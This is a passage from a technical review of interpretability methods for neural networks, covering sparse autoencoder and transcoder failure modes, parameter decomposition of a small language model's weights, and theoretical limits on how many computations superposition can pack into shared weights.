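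In absorption, a general feature remains but fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. A feature for female names might respond to "Mary" and "Jane" but not "Lily", because "Lily" has a feature of its own. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "female name" and "Lily" are directions at right angles, and the word "Lily" contains one unit of each. Using two separate features incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. One feature that points along their sum needs an activation of √2 and gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41*λ*. If the loss instead counts active features, the single feature halves the penalty.

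The holes make ablation misleading, because removing the "female name" feature leaves the "Lily" feature untouched. Splitting may also partly explain why so few features recurred across examples in Li and Subramani's circuits. Several remedies change the training. *Tree SAE* arranges features in a hierarchy, and *C²R* (2026) penalises spreading one property over several features. The problem may also depend on the method. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) saw neither splitting nor absorption in their transcoders by default.

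### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data can give different parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across random seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders did.

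Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared in almost all of them, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

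Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. They think the instability arises partly because two runs may describe the same region of activation space with differently rotated axes. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well in another, which supports this. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of arbitrary directions.

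Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They also identified neuron features, whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared between two seeds | Share of the dictionary | Shared features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
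| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

A dictionary thirty times larger yields barely twice as many stable features. Their total is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many of the features that researchers can find reliably therefore correspond to individual neurons, which the architecture already defines. These neuron features are rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 models, but in late layers they make up 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the highest share in the largest model.

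The number of matching features also depends on whether they are compared by direction or by activation. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or always be active together but point in unrelated directions. Suppose a second dictionary splits a feature into four with the same direction, each active on inputs that carry a quarter of the original's energy (its mean squared activation). All four match the original perfectly by direction, but each has an activation similarity of only √0.25 = 0.5 with it, so the original would have no match at a cutoff of 0.7. Suvorikova and colleagues instead divide each feature's energy among its counterparts, which here gives a quarter to each.

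*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) gives evidence that larger dictionaries do not converge on the canonical set of features some researchers hoped for, one that is complete and impossible to break down further. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the smaller one, so it was incomplete. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of a large dictionary's features, often broke those features into combinations of more basic ones. Leask suggests choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

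### Whether a transcoder computes in the same way

An autoencoder that describes activations badly is unhelpful. A transcoder can be wrong in a worse way, because it claims to show how a layer computes its output, and different algorithms can produce the same output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

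|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons. Olah then made one repeated point 5% of the training data, with the first three inputs at 1 and the others at 0. The transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the layer has no such feature, because training favors one active feature over three. A simple version of this feature would add ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. At the repeated point this gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If *x*₁ rises to 1.1, the layer returns (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

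The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input. In this example, the two Jacobians have a cosine similarity of only 0.58 on the first three inputs, although the outputs agree exactly. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 for transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features alone accounted for all of that similarity, and the remaining features reached about 0.05 by themselves.

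Nobody knows how far below 1 a faithful transcoder should score. Olah removed the false feature in the toy model by penalising differences between the Jacobians, but he doesn't think a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian. Still, 0.05 is very low for features that are supposed to describe the computation.

Neurons also did surprisingly well as a replacement. Ameisen and colleagues had found them worse than transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. After they trained one linear map to correct the output of the most active neurons, the replacement model's predictions came closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the activations fit less well. Transcoders remain better at some specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest activation fell on the right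 phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the original model's computation, since one feature can replace computation in several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows them turning multi-step computations into sums of one-step computations in a toy model with known circuits. The sparsity penalty helps explain why. If a feature writes to four layers with a strength of 1 each, its concatenated output vector has a length of only 2, and the tanh flattens the penalty further, whereas four separate features would each be penalized. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible example in practice. In graphs from ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over many layers, while the cross-layer graph showed no such reinforcement and was much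 easier to read.

### Predicting interventions

The best reply to these objections is that a replacement model can be useful without copying every step of the original, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of changing the original. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers have intervened on it and measured the change in behaviour.

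Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's estimates of that influence. The rank correlation was 0.72. A feature's total influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activity or its direct connection to the output did. In one case, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that ablating the contributions of a group of neuron features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

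One layer after a change, the effects predicted by the local replacement model and those in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over further layers and affected the sizes of the effects more than their directions, especially with larger dictionaries. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the layer at which the intervention had the largest effect. These checks can support a rough account of a mechanism, but not the individual edges of a graph.

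A successful intervention on a feature doesn't show that the feature is one of the network's own parts either. Korznikov and colleagues found that nearly random features worked as well as trained ones for editing, so predictions from attribution graphs need a similar control. One could build graphs from a transcoder with constrained directions and check whether the correlation between their predictions and the effects of real ablations falls well below 0.72. A large drop would be much better evidence for the learned features than the current correlation.

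## Parts made of weights: parameter decomposition

A transcoder replaces a layer's weights with new ones, so it can produce the right output through a different computation from the layer's. Parameter decomposition keeps the original weights and writes them as a sum of parameter components. Each component is a vector with one number for every weight in the network, and the network should need only a few components to process each input.

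A matrix with four weights shows how this can work:

| | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| *A* | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| *B* | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

*A* and *B* add up to *W*. The input (1, 1) needs only *A*, and the input (1, −1) needs only *B*. Both components use all four weights, so their Jaccard index is 1, and no mask over whole weights could separate them.

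A component can also span several neurons, heads or layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. They think a single vector in weight space would still hold this fact. Changing the weights along that vector would alter the output on inputs that use the fact, and removing the vector would not affect the output on other inputs.

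Local loss landscape decomposition, a related method, looks for a set of directions in weight space so that only a few are needed to reconstruct the gradient for a single input. The methods below define their components by ablation instead.

### The description-length objective

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method of Braun and colleagues, looks for the components that give the shortest description of what the network uses on each input. Suppose a network has *C* components, all of rank one, and it takes *α* bits to record how strongly a component acts on an input. Recording all of them takes *Cα* bits. If only *k* components matter, it is shorter to list those and leave out the rest, which takes

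*k*(*α* + log₂*C*)

bits, because each entry also has to identify its component. With 1,024 components, 8 bits per strength and five active components, the full record takes 8,192 bits and the short list takes 90.

Two rank-one components that always act together can share an index. Listed separately they take 36 bits in this example, and merged into one component of rank two they take 26. For components of any rank, the description length of one input is

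log₂*C* · (number of active components) + *α* · (total rank of the active components)

The number of active components expresses minimality, and their total rank expresses simplicity.

The value of *α* determines which components should merge. Suppose two rank-one components are each active on 10% of inputs and both active on 8%, so at least one is active on 12%. At *α* = 8, they take an average of 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 bits per input if kept separate and 0.12 × 26 = 3.1 if merged, so merging is better. At *α* = 30, the figures are 8.0 and 8.4, so they should stay separate. At *α* = 0 everything merges into the whole network, while a very large *α* leaves only rank-one components. The researcher therefore has to choose how fine the parts should be, because the objective doesn't determine it.

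Gradient descent cannot minimise counts and ranks directly, because they change in jumps. Braun and colleagues therefore use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keep the *k* components with the largest estimates, and train those *k* to reproduce the output without the others. They penalise the matrix's singular values, each raised to a power below one, instead of its rank. Another loss term makes the components add up to the original weights.

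This recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including one that computes 100 simple functions with fewer than 100 neurons. But the results were sensitive to *k*. In that model, an average of one function was active per input. With an average of 1.28 components per input, some functions were spread over several components. Lowering the average to one made more components perform two functions. Nobody knows the right number in advance for a real network.

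### Rank-one parts and random ablations

Every component in the attribution-based method is as large as the network, so a thousand components take up as much memory as a thousand networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits each weight matrix into much smaller subcomponents of rank one:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activations with *v* and outputs *u* scaled by the result. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent needs 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can find computations in superposition.

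The method also drops the fixed *k* and the gradient estimates. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict the causal importance *g* of each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that it has to stay. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a random mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

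where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0.6 gets a strength between 0.6 and 1. The loss penalises any change in the network's output and also penalises high importances. Without this second penalty, the auxiliary networks could do perfectly by rating every subcomponent as essential.

The random strengths rule out a false decomposition that Braun and colleagues describe. One could invent a separate component for each task, unrelated to how the network does the task, and then add a last component equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones. The components would sum to the original weights, and each task would need only one component. But if some of the supposedly unused components stay on at random strengths, they interfere with the task and change the output.

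*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the mechanisms of the three earlier toy models, as well as two harder ones on which the attribution-based method struggled.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach from toy models to a small language model. Besides parameter faithfulness (adding up to the network's weights), minimality and simplicity, they require mechanistic faithfulness, which means that any set of components that includes the important ones must be enough to compute the output.

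Each weight matrix also has a remainder component Δ, which is the matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. The subcomponents and Δ therefore add up exactly to the matrix at every stage of training. Δ always has an importance of zero, so the subcomponents have to work without it, and it cannot store anything the network needs.

The training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Property |
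|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks that a search finds | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances | Minimality |
| Frequency minimality | High importances, more heavily for subcomponents that are often important | Simplicity |
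| Remainder size | Large remainders | Parameter faithfulness |

The frequency term favors splitting up a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs, which can happen even when its rank is limited to one. If a subcomponent is fully important on *n* tokens in a batch, its penalty is proportional to *n* · log₂(1 + *n*). A subcomponent that does two jobs on 100 tokens each has a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job lowers the total to 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,330. The ordinary importance penalty would be the same either way.

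Adversarial masks are a stricter test than random ones because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have an importance of zero, and 500 of them each raise a score by 0.1 while the other 500 each lower it by 0.1. Setting each subcomponent's strength randomly between 0 and 1 typically changes the score by about 0.9. Removing the 500 that lower the score and keeping the rest at full strength raises it by 50. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination, but a gradient-based search can find it.

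The strictness helps researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and a second set explains its output on a different input, the two sets together should work on both inputs, because neither set disturbs the other. Researchers could then build an account of the whole network from accounts of single inputs.

But the same example shows why complete robustness may be undesirable. Each of the 1,000 subcomponents has a tiny effect, and a sensible description of the network would leave them all out. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. That requirement seems reasonable for editing but hard to specify when the goal is to understand the whole network.

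### A language model with 67 million weights

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights, of which 28 million are outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents. They allowed for 38,912, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 were important at each token.

The original model's average loss on held-out text is 2.71. With all the subcomponents but without the remainders, the loss is 2.72. It rises to 2.84 under random masks and to 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so these subcomponents miss much of what it learned later. The corresponding figure for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of GPT-4 is 10%. The comparison is rough because it assumes that training compute was used about equally efficiently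 for both models.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. Parameter decomposition increased the loss less at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP block or active weights. But it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's activations, and its lead disappeared when all the methods had the same objectives. Its remaining advantage was that it did not overfit to its training objective, whereas transcoders did worse when the evaluation differed from the training.

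To test interpretability, a language model had to pick out the one text example in a set that did not activate the same part as the others. Subcomponents scored about as well as features from ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 counted as inactive. They scored better than features from transcoders trained on the final output.

Parameter decomposition has a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, and neither sparsity nor accuracy changed much, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries used almost all the extra features. Splitting a subcomponent into narrower versions fails in parameter decomposition because the versions that should be inactive may stay on, which makes the output too large.

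Even when the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves can differ between runs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compared two full decompositions of this model with different random seeds. The average best-match cosine similarity was only 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.51 for those they read. These values are far above what random directions would give, but a similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Some of the variation is harmless, since a mechanism of rank two or more can split into rank-one pieces in many equivalent ways. Comparing whole mechanisms instead of pieces would show how much of the variation is harmless.

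### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders leave attention patterns unexplained, while parameter decomposition applies to attention matrices in the same way as to MLPs. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. The query and key matrices are both sums of subcomponents, so the score is a sum over pairs of them:

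score = Σ (*v*_q · *x*) (*u*_q · *R* *u*_k) (*v*_k · *x*′)

Here *x* and *x*′ are the activations at the current and the earlier token, and *R* is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. A pair of query and key subcomponents affects the score only if the current token activates the query subcomponent, the earlier token activates the key subcomponent, and the two match at that distance. The model's second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so each of its six heads has 720 possible pairs.

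Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this layer, a single pair of subcomponents produces that behaviour in several heads. The pair's query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

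The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, again in most heads, including the one that attends most to the previous token. Ablating that whole head would damage both previous-token and boundary attention and fully remove neither. This is a good reason to doubt that heads are the right parts, though the evidence for the punctuation pair comes from its contribution to attention scores, not from ablation.

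Other behaviours are more local. One query subcomponent, with most of its weight in a single head, activates on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. Without such a word, no key subcomponent matches the query, so the strong activation has no effect. The subcomponent sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

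### Six parts or 150

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues used two methods to look for the subcomponents behind this prediction.

Without adversarial masks, they found just six subcomponents, which form two paths. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through the first MLP block and the attention in the last layer. The other two detect the verb in the third MLP block and make a pronoun more likely. The six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model.

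This explanation is badly incomplete, although it is short and easy to believe. When an adversarial search chose damaging strengths for the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Requiring robustness to such choices produced a set of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under adversarial search. The original six were enough to promote "her", but they did not suppress the computations that promote other words.

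The comparison matters for every method that learns masks and tests them only with the rest of the network switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published subnetworks have the same weakness. A small subnetwork can even outperform the original model because it leaves out computations that push the output towards other answers.

The larger set isn't a complete explanation either, because they did not try to interpret all 150 subcomponents. They also ran the analysis on "The prince lost his crown" and found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which occur at the same positions in both sets. The Jaccard index is therefore 0.44, which is consistent with two prompts that differ in one word and its consequences. The prince's short path seems to be a default, because the model predicts "his" even for the princess when only those six subcomponents remain.

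### Editing the weights by hand

A subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so a researcher can change what it writes without changing when it acts. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues edited how the model predicts emoticons. They had found six subcomponents in the third MLP block that respond to the opening character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed one of these to write the direction that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

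The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights of the same matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the dataset more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. The manual edit might therefore be useful when examples are scarce. However, they chose the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it, and it is unknown how often that is true of other tasks.

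### Decomposing only what one task needs

Fully decomposing even this small model takes a lot of computing power, and a frontier model would take several orders of magnitude more. Vigouroux and Sharkey use less by decomposing only the mechanisms that act on chosen inputs.

Targeted decomposition trains on both the chosen inputs and general text, because the ordinary method would work poorly on the chosen inputs alone. The activations on a few prompts point in only a few directions, so they don't determine what the subcomponents should do in the others, and removing a subcomponent could have arbitrary effects on different text. On the chosen inputs, training ablates the remainders adversarially, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output on their own. On general text, the remainders always stay on. Training penalizes importances on both kinds of input, which pushes any mechanism that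 only general text uses into the remainders.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to CSS, the language for styling web pages, in the same four-layer model. They found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English text, it tended to repeat "the".

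Some of the 1,638 parts used for CSS also serve other purposes, so removing all of them would also harm other abilities. Vigouroux and Sharkey shortlisted subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely active on general text. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing the subcomponents they tested made predictions worse on CSS and did not change predictions on other languages.

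They also decomposed a 12-layer model on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one completion stopped the model from producing it, with almost no effect on other text. Swapping what two pairs of subcomponents write made the model complete the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np". This is better evidence than reconstruction, because the subcomponents were not trained to work after a swap. However, the test is an easy case, with short phrases that the model has memorised.

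The parts a decomposition finds depend on the inputs chosen. In the four-layer model, the two import prompts involve 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition but only 77 of the targeted one. Subcomponents that always act together on two prompts can merge, even if they do different things on other text. Finding finer parts requires including inputs on which those parts act separately.

Redundant mechanisms can also leave a circuit incomplete, and this is a more serious problem. When two mechanisms do the same job, the minimality penalty favours keeping one and treating the other as unimportant. Adversarial ablation doesn't detect the omission, because removing the spare mechanism is harmless while the chosen one remains. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that can copy a number through either of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved.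 A preliminary test suggests that the CSS decomposition misses some too. An engineer who removes all the parts found for a fact may therefore leave a working copy of it in the remainders.

### More features than dimensions

All these methods assume that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights and that one can remove any combination of the unused ones. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity, and it can fail in a very simple layer.

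Suppose three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each represent a feature, and a layer multiplies every input by five. The natural components, 5*vv*ᵀ for each feature vector *v*, each map their own vector to five times itself, as the layer does, but they don't add up to the layer. The three matrices *vv*ᵀ add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the components add up to 7.5 times the identity, while the layer is 5 times the identity. Shrinking each component by a third corrects the sum, but then each one alone maps its vector to only 3.33 times itself.

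No other choice of linear components solves this, because no linear component can act on one feature and ignore the other two. The three vectors add up to zero, so a component that outputs zero for two of them must also output zero for the third.

One reply is that the three features can share one mechanism. The layer treats every input the same way, so it has a single mechanism of rank two. Two subcomponents at right angles, each scaling its own direction by five, add up exactly to the layer's matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* includes a similar toy model, in which five features pass through a two-dimensional identity matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the full decomposition finds two always-active subcomponents for that matrix, and one subcomponent per feature in the matrices before and after it.

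The three-part split also fails under ablation. When the input is the first vector, its own component alone gives the correct output, which is five units long. If the second component stays on, the output is 6.6 units long and points 19 degrees away from the correct direction. Training with partial ablations would therefore give these three parts a high loss.

I find this reply convincing for a layer that only scales its input, because the failure reflects a real property of the layer. No change to its matrix can alter the output for one feature and leave the other two unchanged. But accepting the reply means accepting parts that mix concepts, rather than one part per concept, wherever the network handles them all alike. Such parts are active on almost every input. They can also change with the data. In the toy model, targeted decomposition on one feature finds a subcomponent for that feature,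 while decomposition on three features finds the whole identity.

Another reply applies to layers that do treat features differently. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, many circuits add up in the weights, and nonlinear functions filter out most of the interference between them. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter linearity holds in these models, with an error about as large as the noise already in the output. When they tested it on their network with 100 functions, removing random combinations of inactive components changed the result little.

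Experiments have not yet settled whether large trained networks satisfy the assumption. In the four-layer language model, random masks damage the output modestly, but masks found by a long adversarial search ruin it. This might mean that the mechanisms aren't additive, that the decomposition is inaccurate, or that these masks combine many small interference effects. Running the same search on a network with known superposed circuits, using the correct components, would show how much damage interference alone can do.

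### From subcomponents to computations

A mechanism may have rank-one subcomponents in several matrices, so a complete decomposition has to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues cluster them by description length. One cluster contains attention subcomponents from two layers, all of which respond to opening angle brackets.

The clustering compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens. For example, induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it will come next. Their query part acts at the current token and their key part at an earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned the clustering carefully and rarely used it in their analyses, so most of the parts they describe are pieces of single matrices. Better clustering might group the 150 subcomponents for "her" into a more manageable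 number of mechanisms.

Even a perfect set of components would not fully explain the computation, because the components sum to the network's weights but their separate effects do not sum to its output. Suppose one subcomponent contributes 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −3. The neuron outputs 0. Without the second subcomponent it would output 2, so that subcomponent matters. But the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based graph would show no influence from either.

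Researchers cannot calculate the model's output from the attribution graphs without the model itself. To replace these graphs, they would have to describe how subcomponents combine at each nonlinearity. If 200 subcomponents are active at once, they form almost 20,000 pairs. In a preliminary analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the interactions in MLP blocks seem simpler than they could have been. They suspect that training the decomposition encourages this, because subcomponents that interact strongly with many others are hard to ablate independently.

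## How many computations can share the same weights

Parameter decomposition assumes that many mechanisms can overlap in the same weights, but only a limited number can do so before they interfere with each other. Researchers worked out this limit first for features that a network only stores, and then for computations, where it is much lower.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that squeezes a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

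*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. The number of directions at right angles to each other can't exceed the number of dimensions, so a network with more features than dimensions has to drop some features or let some directions overlap. Overlap does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any one input. Trained networks give some features a dimension of their own, pack others into shared dimensions and drop the rest, depending on how sparse and how important the features are.

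A common result is a regular pentagon, with five features spaced 72 degrees apart in two dimensions. The table gives each feature's readout, before the bias and the ReLU, when the active features have a value of 1.

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
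| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A bias of −0.31 works for the first two rows, because the ReLU then sets every inactive feature to zero. In the third row, it removes the two features that are present and leaves only feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, this happens on 81% of them, which is too often for the pentagon to be useful.

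With more dimensions, feature directions can be nearly orthogonal. When *k* features with random directions are active in *d* dimensions, the interference on any other feature is around √(*k*/*d*), or 0.1 for ten active features in 1,000 dimensions. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space can store many more features than it has dimensions.

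A neuron can represent several features (be polysemantic) even when the network is wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues review experiments on such networks in which random starting weights sometimes put several features on one neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise in training kept them there.

### Computing on shared neurons

A network that computes with its features has to produce new values while keeping the interference down. One way is to give each computation several neurons and share every neuron between computations. Suppose one neuron serves both "3 and 6" and "2 and 4", and another serves both "3 and 6" and "7 and 9":

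first neuron = ReLU(*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₆ − 1)

second neuron = ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₆ + *x*₇ + *x*₉ − 1)

If inputs 3 and 6 are on, both neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If inputs 2 and 3 are on, the first neuron wrongly outputs 1 but the second outputs 0, so the average is 0.5. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 gives the right answer for "3 and 6", although neither neuron is reliable alone.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more efficient scheme that computes the AND of every pair of *m* features with about *m*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, around 10,000 neurons would compute 500 billion ANDs, each to within a small error.

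Such figures depend on how the units are tuned and on what counts as success. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs so that separate threshold units can read every pairwise AND from it. When only a very small number *k* of the *m* features are active, the number of dimensions ranges from 2*k* ln *m* to 16*k* ln *m*. Tuning the units' thresholds reduces it by a factor of four. The other factor of two depends on whether every output must be right with high probability or the expected number of errors must approach zero. The second requirement is stricter because the units share their inputs, so one unlucky reading can make many outputs wrong at once.

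### Packing whole circuits into one network

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended this approach from logic gates to arbitrary small networks inside a larger one. The large network has too few neurons to give each small network its own, so it spreads several copies of each small network's neurons across shared neurons and averages the copies to recover each value. This works as long as few of the small networks are active at once. They concluded that the number of small networks can grow with the number of weights in the large network, not just its number of neurons.

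Their error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the noise would have grown too fast. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) fixes this with a modified construction for a plain stack of layers. The large network has *D* neurons per layer, each of the *T* circuits has *d* neurons per layer, and at most *z* circuits are active on any one input.

The construction divides each layer of the large network into *d* groups. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second neuron into the second group, and so on. This keeps neurons of the same circuit, which are often active together, from interfering with each other. Within its group, each circuit neuron has *S* copies, spaced so that two circuits never share more than one neuron per group. The large network's weights average the copies, apply the circuit's own weights and write the result to the copies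 in the next layer. There, each circuit shares neurons with different circuits, so that the same ones don't keep disturbing each other.

In a test with hand-set weights, *Rotations in Superposition* packed 557 circuits of four neurons per layer into a network of 1,000 neurons per layer. Only 250 circuits would fit if they couldn't share neurons. Each circuit neuron has six copies, so a circuit occupies 24 neurons in each layer, and the average neuron is part of 13 circuits.

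### How the errors grow

An active circuit also activates neurons that belong to other circuits. At the first layer, this gives the inactive circuits an error of about √(*zd*/*D*), which is 0.06 of the signal in the example when one circuit is active. At the second layer, part of the error comes back. The weights of all 557 circuits remain in the network even when the circuits are inactive, so they pass the small errors on, and some of the noise lands on the active circuit. At layer *l*, the error in active circuits is about

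√((*l* − 1) · *z* · *T*) · *d*/*D*

With one active circuit and constant factors left out, this gives 0.09 at the second layer and 0.21 at the sixth.

The error grows this slowly only if inactive circuits don't respond to small inputs. Neurons used only by inactive circuits then stay at zero and pass on no noise. Otherwise, each layer would multiply the noise by about √(*Td*/*D*), or 1.5 in the example, and the noise would soon overwhelm the signal.

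If every circuit has to work on every input, the largest possible number of circuits is roughly

*T* ≈ *D*² / (*z*²*d*²)

with logarithmic factors left out. Doubling the width of the large network makes room for four times as many circuits. Doubling the width of each circuit cuts the number to a quarter. Since *D*² is the number of weights between two layers and *d*² is the number that one circuit needs, the circuits together cannot have more weights than the network.

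The test shows how far a real network can fall short of this formula. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer. A plain rotation responds to any input, however small, so it doesn't meet the requirement that inactive circuits ignore noise. The authors therefore gave each circuit a switch *α* that turns the rotation on:

new *α* = ReLU(2*α* − 0.5) − ReLU(2*α* − 1.5)

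This is 0 when *α* is below 0.25 and 1 when it is above 0.75, so it removes small errors. But the switch uses two of the circuit's four neurons.

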